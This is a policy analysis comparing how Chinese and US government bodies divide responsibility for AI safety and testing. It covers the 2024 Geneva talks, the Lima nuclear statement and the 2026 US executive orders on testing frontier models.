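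CnAISDA is not formally part of the government. Several people, including Sheehan, have heard that it comes under the NDRC, but it is unclear whether the association has any power beyond that of its members. Some members test models and have influence of their own. For example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an organisation that connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI in July 2025. American evaluators might therefore learn more from a particular laboratory than from the association, although the Beijing Academy would be an awkward partner because the US government put it on the Entity List in 2025.

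### The risk list that agencies can share

TC260 and CNCERT/CC, the national centre for responding to computer emergencies, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. It has sections on principles, risks, technical measures and guidance for developers and users, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* sets out. The risks fall into three groups:

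- Risks in the technology itself, such as flawed training data or a model whose reasoning nobody can explain.
- Risks in how people use it, including cyber attacks and help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.
- Wider effects on society, such as lost jobs and ethical problems, which the first version of September 2024 had covered less fully.

The framework also treats loss of human control over AI as a serious possibility and covers the misuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and change. Version 2.0 added principles for grading a system's risks by how capable it is and where and how widely people use it. An agent running part of a power grid would rank much higher than a weak chatbot in a game.

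The framework is not binding, but a wide range of people helped write it. Sheehan and Scott Singer, in an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, note that the acknowledgements include leading laboratories, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. TC260 is using the framework's list of risks to plan new technical standards. The committee's technical documents can affect regulatory decisions, as when the CAC's offices used its 2024 requirements for chatbots to decide which services to register.

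The framework is useful to American negotiators mainly because it comes from bodies close to the regulator. The MFA may only be stating a diplomatic position when it talks about loss of control, but TC260's listing of the same danger means that the people who write China's testing standards have at least agreed to include it.

### Do the people with power avoid Americans?

Sheehan's observation that power and experience with foreigners rarely go together fits the testing of advanced models well. Diplomats and Tsinghua professors meet Americans regularly but cannot order a test. The CAC can order one, but its extensive dealings with American technology companies date from the early 2010s, when those companies still hoped to enter the Chinese market. The agency still hosts the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI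 cooperation* (2026) describes one foreign guest in November, Debora Comparin, who works on digital identity for AI agents and wanted to know what Chinese developers were building. Such visits make the CAC less isolated, but they give its officials little practice in negotiating with a foreign regulator.

Trade is a clear exception. He Lifeng has power, access to Xi and years of experience with American negotiators. MOFCOM's officials have similar experience and some authority over exports. The police are another exception, since the MPS ran a working hotline with American law enforcement a decade ago. But these officials lack knowledge of advanced AI, or authority over the companies that build it. MOST is harder to classify. Its vice-minister Wu Zhaohui, a former AI scientist, represented China at the British AI summit in 2023, and the ministry has since gained access to the leadership but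 lost part of its regulatory role.

Decades of commercial disputes have given China trade officials who are both powerful and used to dealing with Americans. It has had only a few years to develop such officials in AI, so part of the problem may fade if the two governments keep meeting. The MSS and the PLA will probably remain secretive because of the nature of their work.

### Changes since July 2026

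The NDRC has become more visible. On 17 July, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, it and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation on AI, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). Most of the plan concerns development, including data, computing power and training. But the Chinese text, which Yicai published as *国家发改委发布人工智能合作发展行动计划* (2026), also calls for sharing information about cyber threats and cooperating in emergencies.

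Wang Ruomeng went further on 3 November, citing several AI security incidents around the world that year and calling for countries to coordinate on notices of software vulnerabilities, risk warnings and emergency response, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). The planned incident channel with Washington would have similar tasks. Asia Society had described the NDRC as occupied with infrastructure and industrial policy rather than model safety, which now looks a little out of date. Still, Wang's statement does not mean that the NDRC would staff the channel, because Wang was speaking about multilateral cooperation, and much of this work inside China belongs to CNCERT/CC, which is under the CAC.

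MOFCOM has also gained a part in AI diplomacy. On 24 September its spokesman, He Yadong, announced that China and the US had held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In May the MFA had announced the plan for a dialogue, so AI talks had moved at least partly into the economic channel.

The security agencies want more of a say too. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article in a CAC magazine in which he called for closer coordination among departments, stronger security reviews and a platform to monitor AI risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) does not mention which agency would run the platform. Chen called for better coordination three years after the NDRC reportedly took on that job, but this is weak evidence that the NDRC has failed,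 because Chinese officials call for better coordination on almost every subject.

On 14 September the government issued version 3.0 of the safety framework, which puts more emphasis on AI agents, robots and other machines that act in the physical world. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law says the framework is not mandatory but regulators may follow it. Testing is developing more slowly. In July, Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reported that the authorities had begun building a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). These problems are very different from the loss of control that the framework describes.

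On 6 November the legislature ratified an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China plans to host in Shanghai. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had predicted that such an organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main body for AI safety work abroad, while the CAC concentrated on domestic rules. It may do so in multilateral diplomacy, but it could hardly act as China's counterpart to CAISI, because it would also answer to other member states. On the same day lawmakers removed Li Lecheng as minister of industry and information technology. He was the only official whom Americans preparing to deal with MIIT could be sure of, and Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) gives neither a reason for his removal nor a successor.

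China still has no national law on AI. The justice minister promised in the spring to speed up research on one, and Wang said on 3 November that the government would accelerate work on a basic, comprehensive law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported. Its drafters could write the NDRC's coordinating role into law, or give one agency the power to stop a dangerous model before its public release. They could also leave each ministry's powers as they are, which would be the easiest option for the ministries to accept.

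## The Geneva meeting and the Lima statement, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed at their November 2023 meeting in Woodside, near San Francisco, to bring government experts together. Martina and Hunnicutt report in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that Antony Blinken and Wang Yi agreed in Beijing in April 2024 that the talks would go ahead. About nine officials from each country talked for seven hours (The Japan Times, 2024).

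Before the meeting, American officials said they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced systems and told reporters not to expect any agreement, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They also ruled out joint research and any negotiation over American technology controls. The Chinese delegation therefore went to Geneva knowing that the Americans would not negotiate over their limits on advanced chips, which were Beijing's main grievance on AI.

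### Who was in the room

The table uses the lists that the White House and China's Foreign Ministry published after the meeting. Geopolitechs translated the Chinese list. The grouping by type of work is approximate.

| Work | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of delegation | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC); Seth Center, acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology at the State Department | Yang Tao, head of the MFA's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs |
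| Staff of the top leaders | NSC | Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission |
| Diplomacy | State Department | MFA |
| Technology, industry and planning | Commerce Department | MOST, MIIT, NDRC |
| Regulating AI services | None | CAC |
| Armed forces | None listed | None listed |

On paper, the Chinese delegation covered more of its government than the American one did. But it had only about nine people from six bodies, so most of them can have sent only one or two. Neither government named anyone except the heads of delegation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the CAC sent an engineer or someone from its international office. They also cannot tell which part of the Commerce Department was represented. The department housed both the US AI Safety Institute, a new body for testing models, and the bureau that enforces export controls.

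Neither government listed a defence official, although the Americans had said beforehand that military uses of AI would come up. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) was also absent. Beijing would probably have included it if Chinese leaders had expected to negotiate specific export controls.

### What each government said afterwards

The US government called the meeting candid and constructive, and the Chinese government called it in-depth, professional and constructive. The White House added that American officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Its spokesperson, Adrienne Watson, did not explain what misuse she meant (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). Geopolitechs took this to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and thought the coming election gave the administration a reason to mention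 them in public.

China's Foreign Ministry recorded a stern protest against American "restrictions and pressure" in AI. The Chinese word translated as "pressure", *dǎyā*, is closer to "suppression". Chinese officials also wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules, while the Americans spoke only of building a global consensus. Neither government's summary mentions nuclear weapons, though The Japan Times reported that officials from both countries had stressed that they wanted to prevent a computer from starting a nuclear war.

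Four people who attended have since given a harsher account. They told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The Chinese delegation also proposed joint research projects, which Washington had already ruled out, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). The newspaper's four sources are anonymous. The only participant it names is an American, Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department, so their account may be the American delegation's view of the Chinese one.

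Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the meeting produced no significant results but that the two delegations did identify areas of risk that needed more work.

### Would different delegates have helped?

MacCarthy and Schonander think the discussion drifted towards politics and trade because American technical experts were facing Chinese political officials. The published lists only partly support this. The Americans may well have brought more people who worked on extreme risks full-time, but Chhabra and Center were policy officials, and four of the six Chinese bodies deal with technology, industry or regulation.

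More Chinese experts might not have changed the conversation much either. Geopolitechs describes a similar division among specialists in several unofficial discussions that its author joined in the months before Geneva. The Americans wanted to know whether China took seriously the danger that AI could help somebody make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Most of the Chinese were more concerned about China's right to develop AI and how far American controls would go. Some also thought China was already ahead in regulation, because its companies had to pass safety evaluations while American companies had only made voluntary commitments.

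Geopolitechs gave more weight to Beijing's choice of the MFA's North American department over its arms-control department, and concluded that China was mainly managing its relations with the United States, much as in climate talks. The presence of the Party's foreign affairs office fits this view. The presence of the four technical and economic agencies fits it less well, because Beijing did not need them to deliver a protest. They may have come mostly to listen. Yang's department was also an ordinary choice, since the meeting followed from a summit with an American president.

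Asia Society disagrees with MacCarthy and Schonander about the American delegation. It says general diplomats and NSC staff ran the channel, without institutions that had both technical capacity and authority over advanced models. That is fair to the Americans, since no US agency could stop a company from releasing a model. But it is too sweeping for the Chinese delegation, which included the CAC. The CAC had power over public chatbots, though that power had little bearing on the runaway systems the Americans wanted to discuss.

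The best explanation is that the two governments wanted different things from the meeting. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) describes the delegations much as MacCarthy and Schonander do, but puts more weight on their aims: the Chinese hoped to get export controls lifted, and the Americans hoped for a detailed discussion of extreme risks. In 2024 Washington rejected any deal that would have eased chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety, and Singer thinks it should do so again. A delegation of Chinese engineers could have said more about testing models, but with that deal ruled out, it would have had no more reason to promise anything.

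Suspicion made this worse. Sullivan told the Times that Chinese officials "naturally view" American proposals to limit a technology as a trap. He also thought they found talk of losing control of AI abstract, because China was more interested in using AI across its economy. Remler doubts that they were as indifferent to the most advanced systems as they claimed. If he is right, the delegates were taking a negotiating position, and Beijing could have told any other delegates to take the same one.

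### One sentence on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after the American election. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) has almost identical wording but adds "instead of AI" after "human control". The American sentence does not mention AI, but it appears in a paragraph about AI, and the next sentence calls for care in developing military AI generally.

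The promise rules out a machine that decides to launch a nuclear weapon, but not software that studies satellite data and warns a president that missiles are coming, even though a false warning could lead a human to order a launch. The Los Angeles Times described the accord as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which goes well beyond either government's wording.

Washington had already made a broader promise on its own. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon committed to keeping a human involved in all actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. In May 2024 a State Department official urged China to match the American commitment, according to RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024). At Lima, Xi accepted the part about the decision itself.

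Even that took more than a year to negotiate, according to Sullivan. Just before the 2023 Woodside summit, outside experts had identified nuclear weapons as a possible area of agreement. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported that one of them, the former State Department and NSC official Joe Wang, expected any deal with China to be "low-hanging fruit". Sullivan thinks there is no low-hanging fruit with the Chinese government. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing to it with Washington would show that Beijing differed from Moscow.

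Neither government seems to have said who negotiated the wording. Sullivan and Wang Yi are the most likely negotiators, because they met repeatedly between the summits and discussed AI in Beijing that August. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva meeting with producing the statement. But if the negotiation took more than a year, it began before the Geneva meeting, which was at most one step in it. The State Department and the MFA cannot have completed the negotiation in their formal arms-control talks, because Beijing had suspended those talks in July.

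### Who would have to keep the promise

In the United States, the Pentagon would have to carry out the Lima statement, mainly through Strategic Command, which operates the nuclear forces. In China, the Central Military Commission (CMC) would have to give orders to the Rocket Force, which has the land-based missiles, and to the navy and air force units with nuclear weapons. None of these bodies is on the Geneva lists, and the American text from Lima gives none of them a task.

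Neither government appears to have published steps for carrying out the promise, such as a definition of human control or a way to check compliance. In Lima, Sullivan called the statement a foundation for further work but told reporters "I'm not projecting that there will be further steps", according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). When a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would implement the agreement, Sullivan said he had none.

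The statement may not have required either military to change anything. Sullivan did not believe that anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon already had its 2022 policy. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons, so they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The negotiation could still have been long, as Sullivan describes, because the hard part for Beijing was making the statement together with Washington. Xi and his diplomats had to make that decision, rather than missile officers.

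That is largely why the lack of matched agencies did not matter. Biden was commander-in-chief and Xi chaired the CMC, so each had authority over the people who would have to keep the promise. A promise about testing civilian AI would have required a regulator to write a test and a company to hand over a model. The Lima statement shows that leaders can agree on a principle without matched agencies, but it is weak evidence that they can carry out anything more complicated that way. Outsiders cannot confirm that it changed any military's plans. China-US Focus had warned in June 2024 that parallel statements of this kind would be difficult to verify and enforce.

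### Why there was no second meeting

In late August 2024 Sullivan and Wang agreed to arrange a second round of the AI dialogue "at an appropriate time", according to Xinhua (2024). Sullivan spoke to reporters in Beijing of "work towards another round" (White House, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference*, 2024). Neither government announced a date, and the second round had not taken place when Biden left office on 20 January 2025.

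In the meantime, experts held the second session of an unofficial AI dialogue by video on 7 August. The group included Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington. Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, led the Americans, according to *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024) by CPIFA, the Chinese institute that organised its country's delegation.

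Sullivan's explanation is that Beijing was in less of a hurry. He told the Times that Xi and Wang believed cooperation was necessary and had authorised the talks, but saw them as a longer-term process. The phrase "an appropriate time" is consistent with that.

The American election probably gave Beijing another reason to wait. RSIS had warned a week after Geneva that Trump might suspend the talks, and Chinese officials could see that any working arrangement with Chhabra and Center might last only until January. Xi did agree to the Lima statement when Biden had two months left in office, but the statement required nothing further from Biden's officials, whereas a dialogue depends on the same officials coming back.

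Export controls may have lowered Beijing's interest further. Xi raised them again at Lima, and Biden defended them. But they were already in force before Geneva, and the Chinese delegation still attended, so they explain China's lack of enthusiasm better than they explain why no further meeting took place.

Asia Society argues that who ran the channel was the main reason it did not survive the change of administration. This cannot explain the eight months before Trump took office, when the administration that had sent the American delegation was still in power. The explanation is also doubtful for the period afterwards. The US AI Safety Institute survived the transition under a new name, CAISI, and had the technical knowledge that Asia Society found missing in Geneva. Yet Asia Society itself reports that CAISI's officials have not engaged seriously with Chinese AI safety specialists. A permanent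 agency can keep its experts and files when a president leaves, but it is unlikely to open talks with Beijing if the new president does not want them.

Sullivan says he urged the new president's team to continue the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". The two governments held no formal talks on AI risks in 2025, which supports his account, though he has an obvious interest in blaming his successors for the lapse. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Times that there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal discussions with China on governing AI.

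By then, however, the White House was changing its mind. In April 2026 Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Officials told the Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump travelled to Beijing. Singer also saw more common ground than in 2024. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had begun testing models for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said that its results were similar to his company's. Trump and Xi then agreed to start a new dialogue, but AI Safety in China noted that they left unclear who would take part.

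## How the United States divided AI among its agencies, 2023 to 2026

By the time Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume talks on AI, the State Department had abolished its envoy for critical and emerging technology, one of the two American posts that had led the delegation to Geneva. CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, had a new name, a new mission and a head who had been in the job for a few weeks. Within a month, Trump put a different agency in charge of judging which models were dangerously good at hacking.

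### From a safety institute to CAISI

The present division of labour goes back to *Executive Order 14110*, which Biden signed in October 2023. It used a Korean War-era law on defence production to make companies tell the Commerce Department when they trained very large models, and share the results of their safety tests. Commerce then set up the US AI Safety Institute inside its measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release.

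That October, Biden divided the testing among agencies by subject in the White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-25* (2024). The institute became the companies' main point of contact, the National Security Agency (NSA) took on classified tests of hacking ability, and the Energy Department took on testing for nuclear and radiological risks.

Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, and the companies' duty to report lapsed. In June 2025 Commerce renamed the institute CAISI. CAISI kept the testing agreements but gave more attention to foreign models, and in September it published an unflattering evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Asia Society thinks this work makes CAISI an awkward diplomatic counterpart, because Chinese officials would be exchanging findings with the people who evaluate Chinese models for the US government.

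At about the same time, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, closed the envoy's office in a State Department reorganisation that moved the cyber and digital policy bureau under the department's economic officials. He also created a bureau for emerging threats, including AI, under its arms-control officials. A Chinese diplomat might now look for the person in charge of AI in either part of the department. Asia Society thinks questions of strategic stability belong with the arms-control officials, but doubts that arms-control methods would work for the testing and release of commercial products.

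On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with one in which he told the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The new memorandum also requires the systems they use to be controllable, with clear lines of accountability, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Biden had addressed his memorandum to the commerce secretary, among others. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is not addressed to the commerce secretary, although CAISI is part of the Commerce Department.

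### What each body can do

The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Body | What it can order, test or sign | Dealings with China |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | Negotiates agreements, but cannot test models or regulate companies | Constant |
| Pentagon | Sets the rules for military AI and buys it | Military channels, within the limits Congress set in 1999 |
| CAISI (Commerce) | Tests models that companies volunteer | Very little |
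| Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (Commerce) | Controls exports, including exports of AI models | Contact with MOFCOM, mainly on enforcement |
| Treasury | Imposes sanctions, restricts American investment in Chinese AI, runs a clearinghouse for software flaws | Leads the 2026 AI Dialogue |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Coordinates cyber policy from the White House | No regular role |
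| NSA (Pentagon) | Decides which models count as dangerous hackers | None in public |
| National Nuclear Security Administration, NNSA (Energy) | Tests models for nuclear and radiological risks | Some past work on nuclear security |

The right to sign is more concentrated than the table shows, because by law no department may conclude a binding international agreement without first consulting the secretary of state. Bessent can therefore negotiate a text on AI with He Lifeng, but the State Department must be consulted before the text can bind the United States. So far the two governments have reached a political understanding, which does not require that step.

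CAISI has the broadest experience testing advanced models. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Asia Society calls CAISI a bridge between the companies and the security agencies, and says it needs much more money to evaluate systems that cost billions of dollars to train.

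The NNSA, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, knows less about AI than CAISI but has access to weapons secrets that CAISI lacks. Since April 2024, its staff and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether the models would help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The NNSA and Anthropic then built software that flags dangerous questions. The Energy Department has also worked with China, on a nuclear security training centre that opened in Beijing in 2016.

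The Pentagon's AI offices work mostly on internal matters. In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, told its chief AI office to enforce rules on data sharing across the armed services. Congress also required a committee to assess where AI is heading, including in rival countries, and to report by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). Neither assignment includes talking to the PLA.

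The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has tried hardest to gain authority over AI. Asia Society reports that he made a "major power play" to lead on advanced models and had a large part in drafting the June order. His office was built to coordinate the defence of networks, but advanced models may also pose other dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping their developers' control.

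### Two heads in one month

In April 2026 Commerce appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. The White House forced him out four days later because he had worked for Anthropic. The company was in a dispute with the Pentagon and had fallen out with David Sacks, who had been the president's AI adviser until March. Commerce replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science.

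CAISI's staff evidently kept working after the dismissal, since the centre signed its three new testing agreements within weeks. But anyone who runs the centre now knows that the White House can remove them over a past employer, and most people who understand advanced models have worked for one of a few companies. In June, officials also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they carried out Trump's new order.

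### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked parts of it. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, he reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. The version he signed on 2 June is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the agencies 60 days to set up the following procedure:

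1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations. They consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of NIST.
2. The tests set a threshold of ability. A model above it is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this decision after consulting the other offices.
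3. A company that thinks its new model may qualify can ask the government to check.
4. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
5. The company and the government together choose those partners, such as operators of power grids or hospitals, who get the model early so that they can fix their weaknesses.

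The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, which may come before release to the public. A company that finished a model in September might therefore give only the government access until early October, then add a few banks and utilities, and then release it to everyone else. The order does not require companies to do any of this, and one clause rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence.

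The definition covers only cyber ability, so the procedure would not apply to a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a beginner through making a pathogen. The order also does not name CAISI, but it requires the three lead agencies to consult the director of NIST, through whom CAISI's expertise comes in. Asia Society expects the security agencies to work with CAISI on the tests anyway, which seems likely, since few other officials have the experience.

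The order gives the Treasury a larger role than one would expect of a finance ministry. It is the first of the three lead agencies and had to form the clearinghouse through which the government and companies find software flaws and distribute repairs. Bessent gained a formal role in testing only weeks after the Beijing summit, which qualifies Asia Society's point that the Treasury has not traditionally mattered much in AI. But the specialists central to the procedure work for the NSA, and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the agencies as a consortium led by the NSA. The State Department has no role in the order.

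The agencies finished the framework for companies in early August. The White House showed it to several companies but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders do not know which models it covers, where the threshold is or who the trusted partners are. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing the partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

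The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and it remained so in mid-October. Trump does not appear to have amended the order, but he has added to it with an accord that he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed on 29 September. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a committee of each company's board to read the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text acknowledges that Congress or the agencies might later turn the promises into law.

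### How voluntary the testing is

Ten days after Trump signed the June order, Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and barred foreigners from using them. Officials feared that foreign adversaries could bypass the models' safeguards. Americans lost access to both models too, presumably because US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and a company serving customers online cannot easily tell who is foreign. Anthropic restored access after strengthening the models' security with the government's help.

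OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request, and released it widely only after the administration agreed in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the export controls implicitly threatened every other developer, and that Congress never gave the president this power. The centre is a liberal think tank that consistently opposes Trump, and its paper does not show that OpenAI acted out of fear. But OpenAI said publicly that it had changed its plans because the government asked, which is hard to reconcile with a purely voluntary system.

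The Commerce Department contains both the government's best testers, at CAISI, and an office that can take a model off the market, BIS, but they are separate organisations with separate mandates. BIS can act on what CAISI finds, which CAISI itself cannot do, but its power comes from an export law that Congress did not write with a model's release to Americans in mind. If the two worked as one, Commerce would nearly close the gap between expertise and authority on its own. The June order instead gave the central judgement to the NSA.

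US agencies' dealings with Anthropic show how little they act together. In the first half of 2026, CAISI tested Anthropic's models and the NNSA worked with the company on nuclear safeguards, while the Pentagon was trying to have it treated as a supply-chain risk. A Chinese official could reasonably have been unsure which agency represented US policy.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced on 4 October that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead a task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force. It will coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. The task force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

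Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the named members comes from State, Commerce or the Treasury, and the announcement gave the group no part in talks with China. Trump can add members from those departments or give the group a role in the talks at any time.

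The choice of members makes more sense for domestic policy. The FTC can sue a company for deceiving the public, so it might act against one that advertised its safety controls and then ignored them. Kupor's office is hiring technical specialists for the government under the June order. Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*). He knows how to oversee companies and their auditors, which is close to what the September accord requires. Five days before the announcement, Trump had promised to name someone to oversee that accord, and he may have meant Clayton.

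Congress has given the Force no powers of its own. Clayton oversees the budget for national intelligence, which pays for much of the NSA's work, so he has some influence over the agency that judges covered models. But the NSA's director also answers to the defense secretary and commands the military's cyber forces. If Clayton and the Pentagon disagreed about a model, Wiles or Trump would probably have to settle the dispute.

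### The Chinese official across from an intelligence chief

By title, Clayton's counterpart would be Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. But Chen's Ministry of State Security (MSS) runs spies, catches foreign ones and can detain people inside China, while an American director of national intelligence coordinates other agencies and does none of this. The CIA is a closer match for the MSS's foreign work, and the FBI for its domestic work. The two countries' intelligence services have a precedent for contact, since William Burns, then director of the CIA, quietly visited Beijing in May 2023.

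Clayton is also the more senior of the two in practice. He reports directly to the president, while the MSS comes under a Party commission. Meng Jianzhu headed that commission when he negotiated over hacking in 2015, and its current head would be a closer match for Clayton in rank.

Judged by its work, the Force matches a different Chinese body, the NDRC, which reportedly coordinates departments on AI. In access to the leader, the nearest equivalent is Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. Beijing would have to judge whether Clayton was coming as an intelligence chief, a coordinator or a confidant of the president, and it might be wrong.

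As an intelligence chief, Clayton could discuss a secret report about a model without first asking another agency to release it. But each delegation would suspect the other of collecting intelligence, with good reason. A Chinese engineer who might describe a test to someone from NIST would say very little in front of the MSS and the head of American intelligence. Asia Society has similar doubts about the NSA, which it does not consider a logical participant in the opening talks despite its skills.

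### What Beijing would have to deal with

He Lifeng might ask Bessent how the United States decides that a model is too good at hacking. The Treasury helped design the procedure, but the tests are classified because a published threshold could reveal what American hackers and defenders can do. CAISI has methods it could share more easily, but it has had trouble publishing even its own results. The models belong to companies, and Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders cannot tell whether the secret framework would prevent a company from sharing a model with a foreign government.

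Chinese researchers have long asked for access to AI systems, arguing that they cannot properly assess a system's safety without it. Asia Society warns that Washington tends to see this as an attempt to obtain American technology. Under the present arrangements, no single American official can explain what access would be legal, let alone grant it.

Chinese analysts see the American state as divided but also increasingly capable. Scholars at Fudan University think the June national security memorandum builds up the government's capacity in AI, and they expect it to affect safety rules for military AI and competition over global rules. Asia Society adds that close cooperation between Washington and American AI companies reinforces Beijing's belief that the companies are becoming part of the security state. Both readings give Chinese leaders reasons to keep talking, but also to distrust what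 American testers tell them.

Turnover makes it harder for individual officials to build trust with each other. Zhuang Rongwen has run the CAC since 2018, five years before the American testing institute existed. Seth Center, the State Department envoy who went to Geneva, has left, and nobody took over his post. Sacks, who might have linked the industry to the talks, gave up his White House role in March 2026 when he reached the legal limit on days of temporary service.

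China has its own instability. Xi has purged almost the whole Central Military Commission, and the industry minister lost his job in November. The timing of American instability is easier to predict, because Chinese officials know that a new president will take office in January 2029 and may reverse anything that rests on an executive order. Biden's order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. A Chinese negotiator would be sensible to prefer small arrangements that produce results before 2029.

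### The case for leaving things as they are

Much of this is deliberate. The June order opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and includes a clause against licensing. Trump rejected a broader text in May. Supporters of a light approach argue that the United States leads in AI because companies do not wait for permission, and that licensing would delay them by months when even weeks matter. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned after the GPT-5.6 launch that holding back American models could slow innovation and drive foreign customers to Chinese rivals.

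There is also a reasonable case for dividing the work among agencies. Testing AI models for nuclear risks requires weapons designers, while testing them for cyber risks requires people who know how states break into networks. Putting both groups in one agency would spread secrets to staff who do not need them. Companies may also be franker with CAISI because it cannot punish them. Concentrated power over models could also be abused. Although the Center for American Progress wants more regulation, it fears that a president could favour a friendly company or delay a hostile one in secret.

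These arguments justify the voluntary agreements with CAISI and the separate nuclear tests fairly well. They are less convincing as a defense of how the system has worked since June, because the government has stopped or delayed releases anyway, using powers meant for exports and rules the public cannot read. A&O Shearman sees the June order as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation, and the struggle over who would lead suggests the same. The division of work among agencies is therefore partly deliberate and partly the result of an unresolved dispute within the administration.

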